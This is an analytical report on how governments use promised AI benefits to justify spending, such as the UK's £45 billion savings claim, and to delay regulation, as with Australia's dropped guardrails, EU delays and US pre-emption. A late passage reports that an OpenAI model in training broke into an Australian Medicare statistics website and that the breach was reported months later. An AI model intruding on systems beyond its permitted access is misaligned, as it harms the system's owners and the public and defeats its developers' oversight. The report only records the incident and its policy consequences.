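Laura Gilbert, formerly the government's head of AI, told MPs that the method behind the £45 billion estimate was "perfectly good" but also "a guess". She described some easy gains at the start, from large tasks that don't depend on old computer systems, followed by many projects that might each take a year and a half to save 1%. She said the people working on those projects could be doing something more useful. She did not think anyone would ever be able to announce that the £45 billion had been achieved.

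### A jackpot that depends on staff cuts

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, called the £45 billion a "jackpot for the public sector if we get technology adoption right". He made the gain conditional, but much of the £45 billion may not be money the public sector can spend, as a jackpot would be.

A cashable saving is one that lets a government cut a budget. Suppose software saves each of 100 caseworkers a tenth of their time. Their department saves money only if it employs about ten fewer people, or avoids hiring ten more as demand grows. If it keeps all 100, they can handle more cases or handle them better, which may be worthwhile but doesn't reduce the budget. Baroness Jones told Lord Agnew that a "sizable proportion" of the benefits should be cashable, but gave no figure.

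Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told MPs on 14 October 2025 that most government spending goes on salaries and infrastructure. He said a government therefore could not cut £45 billion from its budgets without "pretty meaningful headcount reductions" or cuts to capital projects (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Davies thought it more achievable to improve services by that amount within existing spending, though he could not judge the figure without knowing how officials had reached it.

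The scale of the promised savings supports his point. The whole public sector spent about £26 billion on digital technology in 2023, so even cutting all of that spending would not save £45 billion. At an assumed £50,000 a year per post, including pension contributions, £36 billion would pay for 720,000 posts, roughly one in eight public sector jobs (own arithmetic). If only half of that benefit were cashable, it would still mean about 360,000 fewer posts. The £6 billion from fraud and error would not require dismissals, because the government would save it by no longer paying out money wrongly.

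Davies also doubted that AI was the place to begin. People in public services had told him that the biggest efficiencies would come from working wi-fi and laptops that didn't take half an hour to start. Many AI tools were at an early stage and depended on good data that public bodies lacked. AI models have improved a great deal since he gave this evidence, but better models do not fix public bodies' poor data.

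### What the Treasury counted

The Treasury kept the £45 billion out of the government's budget calculations. In April 2025, Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, was asked whether the Spring Statement or the official economic forecast included the figure. He called it a long-term potential benefit and said judgements on fiscal effects were for the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent forecaster, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), a copy of the parliamentary record.

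The question was raised again after the Spending Review of 11 June 2025, which set departments' budgets for the following years without mentioning the £45 billion. Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025) reproduces the answer that Darren Jones, then the second most senior Treasury minister, gave on 2 July. He again called the figure a "long-term estimate of the potential benefits" and pointed instead to a smaller commitment, for every department to make savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028-29.

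Departments published two-page plans for reaching that 5%. Davies put their total at about £8 billion to £9 billion, a fifth of the promised sum, which he thought much more reasonable. About three quarters of the plans mention AI, but he complained that they hardly explain how much each project will save. The health department, for example, proposes to keep more of its staff and reduce sickness absence but does not explain how.

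The Treasury was right to leave the £45 billion out of its forecasts. The benefit had no date, cost or department attached to it, and if the Treasury had counted on the money, it would have had to borrow or cut spending when the money did not appear. But leaving the figure out also meant that no department had to deliver it. Departments do have to report on the 5% target every year, and must presumably find the money elsewhere if AI does not help, so patients or staff could lose out.

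The budget included the spending but not the promised £45 billion saving. Emily Middleton, a senior DSIT official, told MPs in November 2025 that £20 billion would go into digital, data and technology modernisation over the Spending Review period, about double the previous amount (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 19 November 2025). This does not establish that the promised saving persuaded anyone. The review contained better reasons for the money, since 28% of central government's systems were outdated in 2024 and the public sector spent about 30% less on technology than comparable organisations. A Treasury official could have approved the £20 billion on those grounds alone. To show that the promise mattered, a researcher would need papers in which officials relied on it.

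At the same hearing, the minister for digital government, Ian Murray, came closer to using a promised saving in place of a budget for a new digital identity scheme, which had no money of its own. When MPs asked how the government would pay for the scheme, Murray said that the cost would come from existing settlements, that nobody could know it until a consultation had ended, and that the scheme would bring "huge efficiencies" that would feed into government spending.

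### The committee's report and the government's reply

In *Rewiring the state* (3 June 2026), MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee list "hype" among four barriers to digital government and give "a supposed £45 billion annual productivity saving" as their example. They argue that such projections damage the government's credibility, demoralise civil servants, and teach them that over-optimism is rewarded more than honesty. Their examples of what can follow from over-ambitious projects include an NHS computer programme and an identity service called Verify.

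The committee wanted digital reform to succeed and considered the problems solvable. It found that money was "undoubtedly" going into digital projects but that poor data prevented the government from judging whether it was well spent. Joe Hill of the think tank Re:State had told MPs that officials occasionally try to map the spending, take a very long time over it and decide not to do it every year.

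The government's formal reply confirmed that it cannot publish annual figures for its digital spending because its financial systems do not allow it, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), dated 22 October. Ministers will consider improvements "over time". The government did agree to write a strategy for depending less on particular suppliers, and promised a plan by the end of 2026 for a taskforce on outdated systems. The committee's account of the reply does not mention the government defending or withdrawing the £45 billion savings figure. Without annual totals for digital spending, the government cannot tell whether its savings exceed that spending.

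By then the department behind the figure no longer existed. In July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged it with the business department and gave responsibility for "digital" to the culture department, as Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026) reports. The change left the future home of the Government Digital Service, which builds shared services such as the GOV.UK website, uncertain. Four months earlier, when asked about progress since the review, Murray had begun his answer with merged teams, a new app and the 13.2 million people who had proved their identity online, as Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2026) shows. These are real achievements, and some of them probably save money, but the number of users does not show how much.

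### Canada's C$2 billion and the EU's €200 billion

Other governments have also announced spending based on AI's expected benefits, often adding new public money, re-announced money and private money together. New public money increases government spending, while re-announced money was already planned, and private money depends on the decisions of companies that might have invested it anyway.

Canada's 2026 strategy contains more than C$2 billion of spending. It combines new measures with ones already announced, according to Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026). The largest items include C$700 million of computing for small firms and a C$500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund for promising AI companies that cannot raise enough capital to expand. Another C$30 million will pay non-profit organisations to teach children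 coding and AI. The strategy also includes a public supercomputer that the government had announced in April, and support for large data centres, which private companies would presumably build.

The Canadian government promises to help raise GDP by nearly C$200 billion, about a hundred times the public spending. Most of that gain would probably come from firms that adopt AI with their own money, rather than from the public spending, and many of them would do so without the strategy. Canadian firms were already adopting AI quickly before it began. Because the public spending is modest, taxpayers would lose little if the promise failed.

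The European Commission announced InvestAI, an initiative to "mobilise" €200 billion, at the Paris summit in February 2025. A group of companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and the EU was to add €50 billion. The Commission planned to draw its first contributions from existing EU programmes, and member states could add money from the regional funds they already receive. Hardly any of the €200 billion was therefore new public money at the time of the announcement.

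The total includes a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories. The Commission planned four, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. This fund, too, was meant to attract private investors as well as spend public money.

| Announcement | Amount | Whose money | How firm it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Spending Review, digital modernisation | £20 billion | Public | In departments' budgets |
| UK, on the day of Clifford's Plan | £14 billion | Private | Plans of three companies |
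| Canada's 2026 strategy | Over C$2 billion | Public | New and already announced measures together |
| InvestAI, private part | €150 billion | Private | Pledge |
| InvestAI, EU part | €50 billion | Public | At first from existing programmes |

A government can have good reasons to include private money in the total it announces. If €1 of public money persuades investors to add €3 that they would otherwise have spent elsewhere, the announcement describes a real effect. But it is hard to find out what investors would otherwise have done, as with the £14 billion in Britain.

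### Lock-in through buildings, power lines and suppliers

A data centre creates much longer-lasting obligations than a training course for teachers, which ends when its funding does. AI chips may be out of date within about five years, but the building and its power supply last for decades. Once a government has paid for those, replacing the chips looks cheaper than leaving a working site empty, and each replacement strengthens the case for the next.

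Committing land and power to AI projects also affects people outside them. If a network operator reserves capacity for a data centre in one of Britain's AI Growth Zones, a nearby factory or housing estate may have to wait for its own connection. If Canada builds power lines and power stations for the 5.5 gigawatts its officials expect AI computing to need, and only half that demand appears, the full cost of building them must still be paid. Governments can limit these risks by making developers pay for connections in advance or guarantee a minimum bill.

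British budget rules have made the problem worse by favouring purchases over upkeep. The Treasury separates capital funding, for buying and building things, from resource funding, for running them. In the review, DSIT reported that running costs made up less than half of central government's digital funding, against 78% in comparable organisations, and that public bodies found capital easier to get. More than a quarter of the outdated systems that departments rated riskiest had no money for repairs. Onwurah's committee wants to raise the share for running costs from 43-46% to 75%, according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Rewiring the state* (2026). The same imbalance would be expensive for AI, since an office that buys a system outright must still pay for computing, updates and staff to check the output.

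Vendor lock-in is a narrower kind of lock-in, in which a customer stays with a supplier because leaving would cost too much. The government can become locked in without noticing. Davies told MPs that the government often does not fully understand what it is buying, or which later choices a purchase rules out. Jason Liggins, who heads Crown Hosting Data Centres, a company part-owned by the British government, said that departments once could not change their IT contractors because the machines stood in the contractors' buildings. The government helped set up Crown Hosting so that departments could change contractors without moving the machines.

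MPs are now most worried about Palantir, an American data company whose software connects NHS records on the Federated Data Platform. They called its growing presence in the public sector "an unacceptable point of weakness". The NHS contract has a break clause that would let the government leave early, but in its October reply the government neither committed to using it nor ruled it out. McCluggage, a former government IT director, argues in the opinion piece *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government’s real tech problem* that the government depends more on Microsoft, whose software is on every civil servant's desktop. He may well be right about the scale of that dependence, since replacing Microsoft would change the daily work of hundreds of thousands of people, whereas the Palantir contract has a date on which the government can reconsider.

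The government told MPs that its new strategy would increase the use of open standards, meaning file formats and connections that any supplier can use. Open standards make it easier to leave a supplier, although staff will still have to learn a new system.

### Who pays if demand disappoints

Demand for a particular data centre can fall short even if AI keeps improving. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given AI test score was falling about thirteenfold a year. If people use AI only a little more than they do now, they will soon need far fewer chips. The data centres will fill up if lower costs lead people to use much more AI, and companies and some governments are borrowing on the assumption that this will happen.

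The Bank of England warned in its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* that AI companies were borrowing to pay for infrastructure and that their share prices looked stretched. If those prices fell sharply, lenders as well as shareholders could lose money, and the losses could spread through the financial system. Links between the companies can make this worse. For example, when a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips, each firm's financial health depends on the other's.

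The Bank described the risk of a crash but did not predict one. The companies' shareholders and lenders would take the first losses, but some losses would reach the public whether or not the government had an AI strategy. Pension funds own shares in these companies and may hold their bonds. A government would collect less tax from a shrinking industry, and might pay more to borrow if investors became nervous.

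Other losses result from how a government spends. If it gives a company a grant and the company fails, the money is lost. If it takes a stake, as Canada's growth fund may do, it also shares the gains if the company does well. The Commission described its InvestAI fund as having layers with different levels of risk, in which the EU budget would reduce the risk for other partners. This is a normal way to attract cautious investors, and it works because taxpayers bear more of any loss. The Canadian government also intends to be a "strategic anchor customer" for domestic AI firms, buying early and in quantity. If it promises to buy a fixed amount for years, it could still be paying for a service after better ones are available.

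Governments risk much less in a slump when they spend on ordinary modernisation. Most of Britain's £20 billion is for services, and a new tax system would be just as useful if data centres stood empty. A slump might even help governments that rent computing power, because owners with spare capacity would cut their prices. When telecoms companies failed after 2000, others bought their fibre-optic cables cheaply and used them for years. Buildings and grid connections could be reused in the same way, but chips, which account for much of the cost of an AI data centre, would lose most of their value within a few years.

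### The case for spending before the benefits arrive

Governments that wait for proof may be unable to catch up quickly. A data centre needs a site, permits, a grid connection and chips, and some of these take years to arrange. The British government accepted Clifford's target of expanding the AI Research Resource, its pool of public computers, at least twentyfold by 2030. If researchers need that capacity in 2030, a decision in 2029 would be too late. But a government can secure the site and the grid connection first, since they take longest and keep their value, and order chips when it knows who will use them.

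Private investors also have little reason to pay for some public uses. A cloud company will build computers for a bank that can afford them, but it has no reason to give a university free computing time to study a rare disease. Investors also have little reason to pay for repairs to government systems, which benefit taxpayers and the people who use the services. In a report on the 2027-28 budget, members of the Scottish Parliament urged the Scottish Government to keep funding its invest-to-save scheme because the digital changes that public services need may not happen without money up front (O'Sullivan, 2026, *MSPs warn public service reform needs upfront investment in digital*).

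Liggins gave MPs an example of how this can work. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions moved its old IT into larger, more efficient buildings from 2018. The department put the saving at £150 million a year and reinvested the money in moving to cloud services. Liggins's company provides the buildings, but he was quoting the department's figure. The saving had nothing to do with AI. Unlike the £45 billion, it came from a finished project, and a single department could count it and decide how to use it.

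Dependence on other countries may be the strongest argument for public spending on computing, in Canada's strategy and elsewhere. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, warned that AI "could be weaponised against us" if Canada continued to depend on technology it did not own. Canadian researchers train models on foreign cloud platforms, and foreign countries often hold Canada's sensitive data. In Britain, Liggins estimated that only 3 to 4% of the public sector's older IT, measured by electricity use, was housed with Crown Hosting, which the Cabinet Office partly owns. He told MPs that the Cabinet Office could veto a change of control and take over the company if necessary.

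The sovereignty argument justifies some purchases better than others. A European gigafactory full of Nvidia chips would keep data and operations in Europe, but the EU would still need an American company for the next generation of chips. Governments therefore have to decide which parts of the technology they want to control. In a parliamentary speech reproduced in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee*, the speaker complained that "sovereignty" had so many definitions that British firms did not know where to invest. The technology secretary had just told MPs that she wanted domestic capability in the most advanced AI models, chips and computing power. These goals are clearer than "AI sovereignty", but each would need its own budget, and American companies spend far more than the British state on all three.

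## How promised benefits affect regulation

Governments also use promised benefits as a reason to delay a rule or drop it. This is harder to trace than spending, because a law that a government never passes leaves no line in a budget. The argument has four steps:

1. AI will bring a large benefit.
2. The proposed rule would reduce that benefit.
3. The reduction would be worth more than the harm the rule prevents.
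4. The government should therefore not introduce the rule yet.

A forecast such as the Australian Productivity Commission's A$116 billion is an estimate of AI's total benefit, but judging a particular rule also requires an estimate of how much of that benefit the rule would remove. A rule that removed 1% would cost Australia about A$1.2 billion a year by the end of the decade, and would be worth having if it prevented more harm than that. A rule that removed none of the benefit would not reduce growth, however large the forecast, and one that made people more willing to use AI would increase the benefit.

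The forecast affects how much could be lost to regulation, since 1% of a large sum is more than 1% of a small one. But it can't show whether 1%, 10% or none of the benefit would be lost, and a politician who quotes only the forecast is assuming that share. Delaying regulation also needs a justification. Waiting makes sense if the government will learn something in the meantime and can still act afterwards.

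### How Australia dropped its guardrails

In August 2024 Australia's industry department published ten voluntary safety standards for AI, which it called guardrails. They included testing models, planning for risks and being open about data. In September, under the industry minister Ed Husic, the department proposed making them compulsory for high-risk uses and requiring companies to show through formal assessments that they complied. In November a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI.

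In December 2024, Australia's Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, commissioned five inquiries into productivity from the Productivity Commission. In the terms of reference, he asked for "quantitative analysis of the measurable benefits" of the Commission's proposed reforms where possible. The Commission could not measure the effect of changing AI rules, and his request helps to explain why its report on those rules included an estimate of AI's effect on GDP instead.

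The Commission's draft, released on 5 August 2025, advised the government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported this advice as a response to AI's "potential economic benefits" and gave the A$116 billion forecast in its next paragraph. SBS's *Australia may have made an AI policy 'breakthrough'* said AI could add that amount "but only if" the government avoided heavy-handed regulation. The Commission's calculation contains no such condition, so SBS altered the forecast much as the British government altered the IMF's.

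Chalmers promised a "middle course" between maximising AI's opportunities and managing its risks. At the government's productivity roundtable later that month, unions wanted employers to be required to consult staff before introducing AI tools, while business groups warned that more regulation would slow adoption.

On 2 December 2025 the Australian government published its National AI Plan, which contained no mandatory guardrails. *Australia's national AI plan has just been released* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) called this "a major reversal". The Plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), said that existing laws on matters such as privacy, consumer protection and online safety would remain the foundation for regulating AI. A new AI Safety Institute would test models and advise existing regulators, and the government would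 "not hesitate to intervene" if more rules were necessary.

The Commission completed its final report eight days later and welcomed the change. It now listed the guardrails and the EU's AI Act as examples of rules to consider only as a last resort. In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026) repeated the policy in its reply to the Senate committee and stated that the AI Safety Institute "will not be a regulator".

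### The Commission's objections to the guardrails

The Productivity Commission thought the guardrails worked well as voluntary guidance, especially for small firms without formal procedures. It had three objections to making them compulsory:

- The proposal ignored existing law, and the possibility of new rules that apply whatever technology someone uses.
- It would have treated every general-purpose model above some unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, which could include the models behind ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT.
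- It regulated procedures such as testing and record-keeping, which do not directly prevent harm, and which some industries already have to follow.

None of these objections depends on AI adding A$116 billion to GDP. If a medical device company already has to test its products, making it prove this to a second regulator is wasteful even if AI adds nothing. The Commission preferred that each regulator first look for gaps in its own laws. Its model was a review by the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices. That review found existing law largely appropriate for AI, but identified many points that needed more work, such as who counts as responsible for a product.

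Some of the evidence indicates that the guardrails would have cost less than the Commission suggests. Many large organisations told the Commission or the earlier consultation that they already followed similar practices. Making the practices compulsory would therefore have cost those organisations little, but it would also have changed their behaviour little. Most of the cost and extra protection would have come from changes at firms that currently do less.

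The Commission did not put a value on the harm the guardrails would have prevented. It listed dangers such as mistakes in health care, discrimination and fraud, and argued that few of them are wholly new. That is a reason to check existing laws first, but the harm could still exceed the lost benefit. In practice the Commission relied on the rule that anyone who wants an AI-specific law should first show a gap that other laws cannot fill. This is a reasonable default, and it would be just as reasonable if the forecast benefits were much smaller.

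In *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* (2025), an article in the public policy magazine *The Policymaker*, the AI researcher Alex Antic agreed that the reviews were useful but wanted them to refine the guardrails rather than postpone them. He objected that the A$116 billion figure leaves out the costs of misuse and regulatory failure. He also doubted that laws written for ordinary products could deal with AI systems that plan for themselves or deceive people.

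### What the EU's data protection law shows

To support the claim that regulation would reduce the benefit, the Productivity Commission relied mainly on studies of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. The studies found several costs:

| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | European firms reduced the data they stored by 26% relative to American firms |
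| Jia and colleagues | Venture investment in technology fell by 24% relative to the United States |
| Koski and Valmari | Profits of data-intensive European firms fell by 1.9 percentage points |
| Janssen and colleagues | The number of new apps entering the market halved |
| IAPP and EY | Firms with at least 5,000 employees spent over US$3 million each on average to comply |

Together these are good evidence that a broad digital law can be expensive, and that the cost affects small firms most. The Commission also cites a study finding that European innovation shifted from products new to the market towards smaller improvements. This shift matters more for productivity forecasts than compliance costs do, because new products account for much of long-run growth.

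The GDPR evidence applies less well to the guardrails. The GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, whereas the guardrails would have covered high-risk uses and powerful general-purpose models. European lawmakers also intended part of the 26% fall in data storage, since the GDPR requires firms to keep no more personal data than they need. The Commission acknowledges that most of the studies cover only the first few years, and that firms may have adapted since. It adds that the GDPR also affected American firms, so some comparisons with the United States may understate the cost.

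Nobody can turn these results into a share of the A$116 billion, because they measure investment, profits, apps and storage, while the forecast depends on how many tasks are worth doing with AI. The results also leave out what the GDPR achieved for people's privacy, which a government would need to know before deciding that such a law was a mistake.

A country can have the GDPR and still be well ahead in AI adoption. In figures quoted in Canada's AI strategy, small and medium-sized firms in Germany and the Nordic countries are far ahead of those in Canada, where data rules are lighter. These European countries also have other advantages, such as wealth and strong digital services, and their adoption might have been higher still without the GDPR. Australia's Productivity Commission noted that Australian firms appear to lag behind their peers abroad, but was unsure how far this had anything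 to do with policy.

The Commission also heard from companies about AI rules. The Australian Information Industry Association described a "wait-and-see" effect on investment while the government decided what to do. MYOB, which makes accounting software, wanted to know what was happening to the guardrails and when. Montu, a healthcare company, feared overreach but said that having no clear rules "creates risks of its own". These firms were complaining mostly about uncertainty, which a pause prolongs. The National AI Plan settled the matter in December 2025, but the policy changed about seven months later, and companies that had treated the plan as final had to adjust.

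### Other reasons for the change

The A$116 billion was one of several things that could have persuaded ministers to drop the guardrails. The most obvious alternative explanation is that Tim Ayres replaced Husic after the May 2025 election. According to Startup Daily, Husic had done much of the work on the guardrails, and the new government had reportedly moved away from it. Ayres told a conference that the government would take its time over AI regulation, which "requires precision".

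The order of events fits both explanations. When the Commission published its draft in August, Information Age still described the government as preparing to regulate, possibly with a dedicated AI Act, and the retreat became public only afterwards. But the new minister had been in office for less than three months when the draft came out, and may have doubted the guardrails before he read it.

Another decision makes the change of minister look more important. In December 2025 the government abandoned plans for a permanent AI advisory body, as Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) reports. The previous year's budget had set aside A$21.6 million for this body and the National AI Centre together. A new minister's different priorities explain the decision, whereas a wish to protect AI's economic benefits does not, because an advisory body puts no duties on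 companies and would not have slowed adoption.

Industry lobbying is also a plausible explanation, since business groups publicly asked for the outcome they got. But AI companies did not get everything they wanted. In its August draft, the Commission had asked whether Australia should let companies train AI on copyrighted material without permission. The promise of growth seemed to support this exception too, but the government ruled it out before the end of the year. Musicians, writers and news organisations had a great deal to lose and were well organised. Most of the people the guardrails would have protected, such as job applicants whom a computer might wrongly reject, did not know they were affected. This suggests that a promised benefit has most influence where the people who would be harmed by acting on it are scattered.

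The evidence for American pressure is weaker. In *Australia shelves AI safety rules to avoid provoking US*, the news aggregator PulseAugur summarises a press report citing unnamed sources who said that ministers wanted to avoid a conflict with Washington. The summary needs to be treated with caution because it is second-hand and calls Donald Trump a former president. The government did announce in the National AI Plan that it would negotiate a technology deal with the United States, which gave it a motive to avoid a dispute, but this does not show that the motive determined its decision on the rules.

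### Delay in the EU

The EU decided to delay AI rules it had already passed. Under the AI Act, companies that supply or use high-risk AI, for example in recruitment or credit scoring, were due to face duties on testing, documentation and human oversight from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its main reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late and some member states had not chosen authorities to enforce the rules.

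The European Commission wanted the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses to begin once the standards were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest for most uses. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed instead on fixed dates of December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys. The Act's bans on certain practices stayed in force.

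Late standards are a good reason for a delay regardless of AI's value, because companies cannot follow instructions that do not exist yet. Economic arguments also played a part. The European Commission presented the wider package as a way to make Europe more competitive, and estimated that it would save companies and public bodies up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Unlike the A$116 billion, this figure is about the rules, so critics can ask which forms and audits will disappear and check the sum. But it counts only the costs of the rules and not their benefits, so it cannot show that Europeans are better off waiting another sixteen months for them.

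Lobbying is better documented in Brussels than in Canberra. For example, campaign groups reported that Siemens wanted some industrial AI taken out of the AI Act. It is harder to tell how much of the Act's delay was caused by Siemens's lobbying, since late standards might have forced a delay anyway.

### Pre-emption in the United States

American opponents of AI regulation have argued more from competition with China than from forecasts of GDP growth. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the measure argued that companies could not follow fifty different sets of rules and stay ahead of China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

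Opposition to the ban was weaker than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the senator who had championed it, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who wanted to keep Tennessee's protections for musicians and for children online, helped bring down the compromise. As in Australia, creative workers helped to defeat a proposal that its supporters had justified by the national interest in AI.

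President Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and it threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so those laws remained in force unless a court struck them down or a legislature repealed them.

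By December 2026 members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). None would override stronger state laws. The race argument persisted, but in these bills it was no longer a reason to stop states from regulating.

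### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada's Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022, combined a new privacy law with duties for companies that build or run "high-impact" AI systems. According to the Productivity Commission, it ended when Parliament was prorogued before the 2025 election. It would be wrong to conclude that promises of AI's benefits defeated the bill, because it had been in Parliament for two and a half years, had critics on several sides, and ended along with all other unfinished bills.

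Promised benefits matter more to what happened after Canada's Bill C-27 failed. The new government could have reintroduced the AI part of the bill, but in June 2025 Evan Solomon, the newly appointed AI minister, said he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on AI's economic benefits. The government's 2026 strategy promises laws on privacy and online safety, but no successor to the AI duties in C-27. Not reviving a bill takes much less effort than defeating one and leaves even less evidence of the reasons.

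### Governments that regulated anyway

The same promises were available to every government, but governments did not all respond alike. In December 2025 the Productivity Commission sorted the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, by their AI laws, counting some American states separately. Places with no AI-specific law in force produced 49% of OECD GDP, those with narrow laws 16%, and those with broad laws (the EU countries, South Korea and Colorado) 35%. The Commission concluded that there was no international consensus. This also means that believing in AI's benefits does not determine whether a government regulates.

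South Korea's government wants the country to be one of the world's leading AI powers. Its AI law, which took effect in January 2026, combines support for the industry with duties for high-impact systems, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Belief in AI's benefits therefore seems to have led the government to introduce the law more gently, but not to abandon it. Japan's law is gentler still, with few duties and no enforcement.

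California has more to lose than almost anywhere, since many of the leading AI companies have their headquarters there. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. AI companies and their supporters had warned that it would drive innovation away. A year later Newsom signed a weaker bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The companies and their supporters influenced what the law requires more than whether the state passed one.

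New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in the same month as Trump's order against state laws. From January 2027, developers with revenue above $500 million will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

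These American laws apply to only a handful of very large companies, so a hospital or small manufacturer that uses AI has no new duties under them. The task-based forecasts count gains in firms that use AI, so laws of this kind reduce the total very little unless developers pass on large costs or withhold their models. The Australian guardrails would have reached further because they covered organisations that use AI in high-risk settings as well as those that build it. The share of the benefit that regulation puts at risk therefore depends on whom a rule covers.

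### Did incidents matter more than forecasts?

California and New York passed their laws before the AI security incidents of 2026, so the laws cannot have been a response to those incidents. Lawmakers there acted largely on forecasts of serious harm, which can serve as promissory claims just as forecasts of benefit can. Australia allows a closer comparison because its government changed course during 2026.

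The first change came in July, when Prime Minister Albanese announced a set of mandatory Australian Standards for AI in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney. He wanted large data centres to pay for their grid connections and put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out, and artists to control the use of their work in training. A new Office of AI in his department would design the standards, with legislation planned for early 2027. In Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*, law professor Kimberlee Weatherall said she was not surprised, because voluntary standards "aren't doing a lot".

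Albanese was as hopeful about AI as ministers had been in December. He called it a "generational opportunity" and said that trying to legislate for every risk could deter investment in Australia. But he also argued that clear rules would attract investors and that Australians would accept AI only if they trusted it. He thought governments had acted a decade too late on social media. Australia was in a strong bargaining position, he said, because AI companies need land and energy, so it must set its terms before they build. In December the government had promised to capture AI's benefits while relying on existing law, but seven months later Albanese presented binding standards as the way to secure them.

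In June, before he gave that speech, an OpenAI model broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not know. OpenAI reported the breach in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The inbox can explain only about a day of delay, since three months had already passed when OpenAI sent the message. The government then commissioned a rapid review.

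On 10 November Albanese announced a safety regulator for companies that develop the most advanced models, with financial penalties. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and use, and quickly report incidents. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. In April it had said that its AI Safety Institute would not be a regulator, and the July speech did not mention a regulator for advanced models.

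The government had chosen mandatory standards in July, before OpenAI reported the breach, so the breach did not cause the whole change. It probably did lead to the rules for advanced models, or at least made them stricter and quicker to arrive. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, notes that a government consultation paper in September had already proposed incident reporting for the training of such models. OpenAI reported the breach that same month, so the proposal may or may not have been a reaction to it.

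The breach also tested the claim that existing law was enough. It remains unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by The New Indian Express. That looks like the kind of gap the Productivity Commission wanted regulators to find before writing AI-specific rules. A government could follow the Commission's advice and still end up with the November policy, but the Australian government found this gap through an AI model's breach rather than a review.

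The incident is weaker evidence for the guardrails proposed in 2024. They were meant mainly for AI that organisations use in high-risk settings in Australia, while this model was still in training at an American company, so compulsory guardrails might not have stopped the incident. Their supporters were right that existing law had gaps, but the proposal did not address this one.

Reacting to incidents has its own drawback, because the law then tends to cover the last thing that went wrong. The assistant minister for technology, Andrew Charlton, has argued that by the time evidence about the most advanced systems is undeniable, it may be too late to get ahead of them. He was arguing for the AI Safety Institute, but his reasoning is close to Clifford's argument for buying computers early. Both argue that a government should spend now because waiting for proof would be worse.

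Australia has also kept using general laws. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies when they use a computer program to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect people. The rule does not mention AI, so it will also cover simple scoring formulas. A job applicant could learn that a computer helped to reject them, which would address one of the concerns behind the guardrails, but the rule does not require anyone to test the program.

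### How strong is the evidence of influence?

A forecast can accompany a decision without having caused it. The kinds of evidence below are ordered roughly by how well they can show cause. Australia has two cases to compare, the effect of the A$116 billion forecast on the guardrails and the effect of the OpenAI breach on the new regulator.

| Kind of evidence | The A$116 billion and the guardrails | The breach and the regulator |
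|---|---|---|
| Presence in texts | In the Commission's report and the press, but not in the safety chapter of the National AI Plan | In the Prime Minister's announcement |
| Timing | The draft came four months before the Plan, and a new minister three months before the draft | The announcement came two months after OpenAI's report, but mandatory standards were already planned |
| Lobbying records | Public submissions, and nothing on private meetings | Nothing |
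| Documents showing reliance | None | A review of the breach, whose 18 recommendations the government accepted |
| Experiments | None | None |

Even the first row is weaker evidence of the forecast's influence than the headlines suggest. The law firm Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies* presents the Commission's warning about regulation as following from the A$116 billion forecast and the GDPR studies together. Readers of the press coverage would have drawn the same connection. But in the Plan, officials justified relying on existing law by citing flexibility and regulators' expertise. They also argued that Australia cannot seize AI's economic opportunities unless people trust the technology, which is as much a reason for rules as against them.

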